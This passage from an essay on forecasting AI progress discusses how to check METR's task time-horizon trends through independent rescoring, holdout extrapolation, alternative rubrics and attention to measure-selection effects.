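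A second team should rescore at least some of the dates, starting with the rubric but not the first team's evidence file, because using the same file would hide any mistakes in the search. If the scores differ, the teams can exchange files. Any difference that then disappears came from the search for evidence, and any that remains probably came from how they interpreted the rubric. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* expects further checking to correct many details, but not to add or remove more than three of the main events.

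A forecaster can also check the series by leaving out some dates, estimating their values from the rest, and comparing the estimates with the omitted values. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend without the short tasks or the models from before 2023, which allows a similar check. In that trend, the horizon doubles every 172 days. Extending it back from GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds in February 2019, compared with the measured two seconds.

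That is a good result for a four-year extrapolation, but the check was easier to pass than it looks. The shortest tasks take people about one second, so GPT-2's measured horizon could hardly have been much shorter.

The same idea works for tasks. METR repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, refitted its curves, and predicted how models would do on that family. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope, which is simpler than the version METR uses, so a more complex formula does not necessarily predict left-out results better.

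The forecaster should also try another reasonable rubric. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to calculate the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The new measure is the point where a model's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves have nearly the same slope, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way. Both rates can be correct, but their average would describe neither measure, so it is better to report each rate with its definition.

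### Are smooth trends a result of selection?

A very smooth series may reflect the choice of measure more than the technology. Suppose researchers try 20 unrelated measures, each with a 10% chance of producing a smooth trend by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is 88%. If they publish only that one, readers won't know about the other 19. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the measure in advance, or at least by listing every measure they tried.

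*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling of METR's time horizons follows almost automatically from the formula METR uses and from its practice of adding only models likely to advance the frontier. The paper is partly right about selection, because leaving out weaker models makes a rising line more likely. But the formula estimates each model's horizon separately and doesn't use the model's release date, so it doesn't force the doublings to be evenly spaced.

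Results from models built after the researchers chose the measure are a better test of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the frontier would have reached eight hours by November 2026, but recent models are at about 40 hours on METR's updated test. The choice of measure therefore doesn't fully explain the rapid growth, but a forecaster who relied on the seven-month rate would have predicted a horizon about five times too short.
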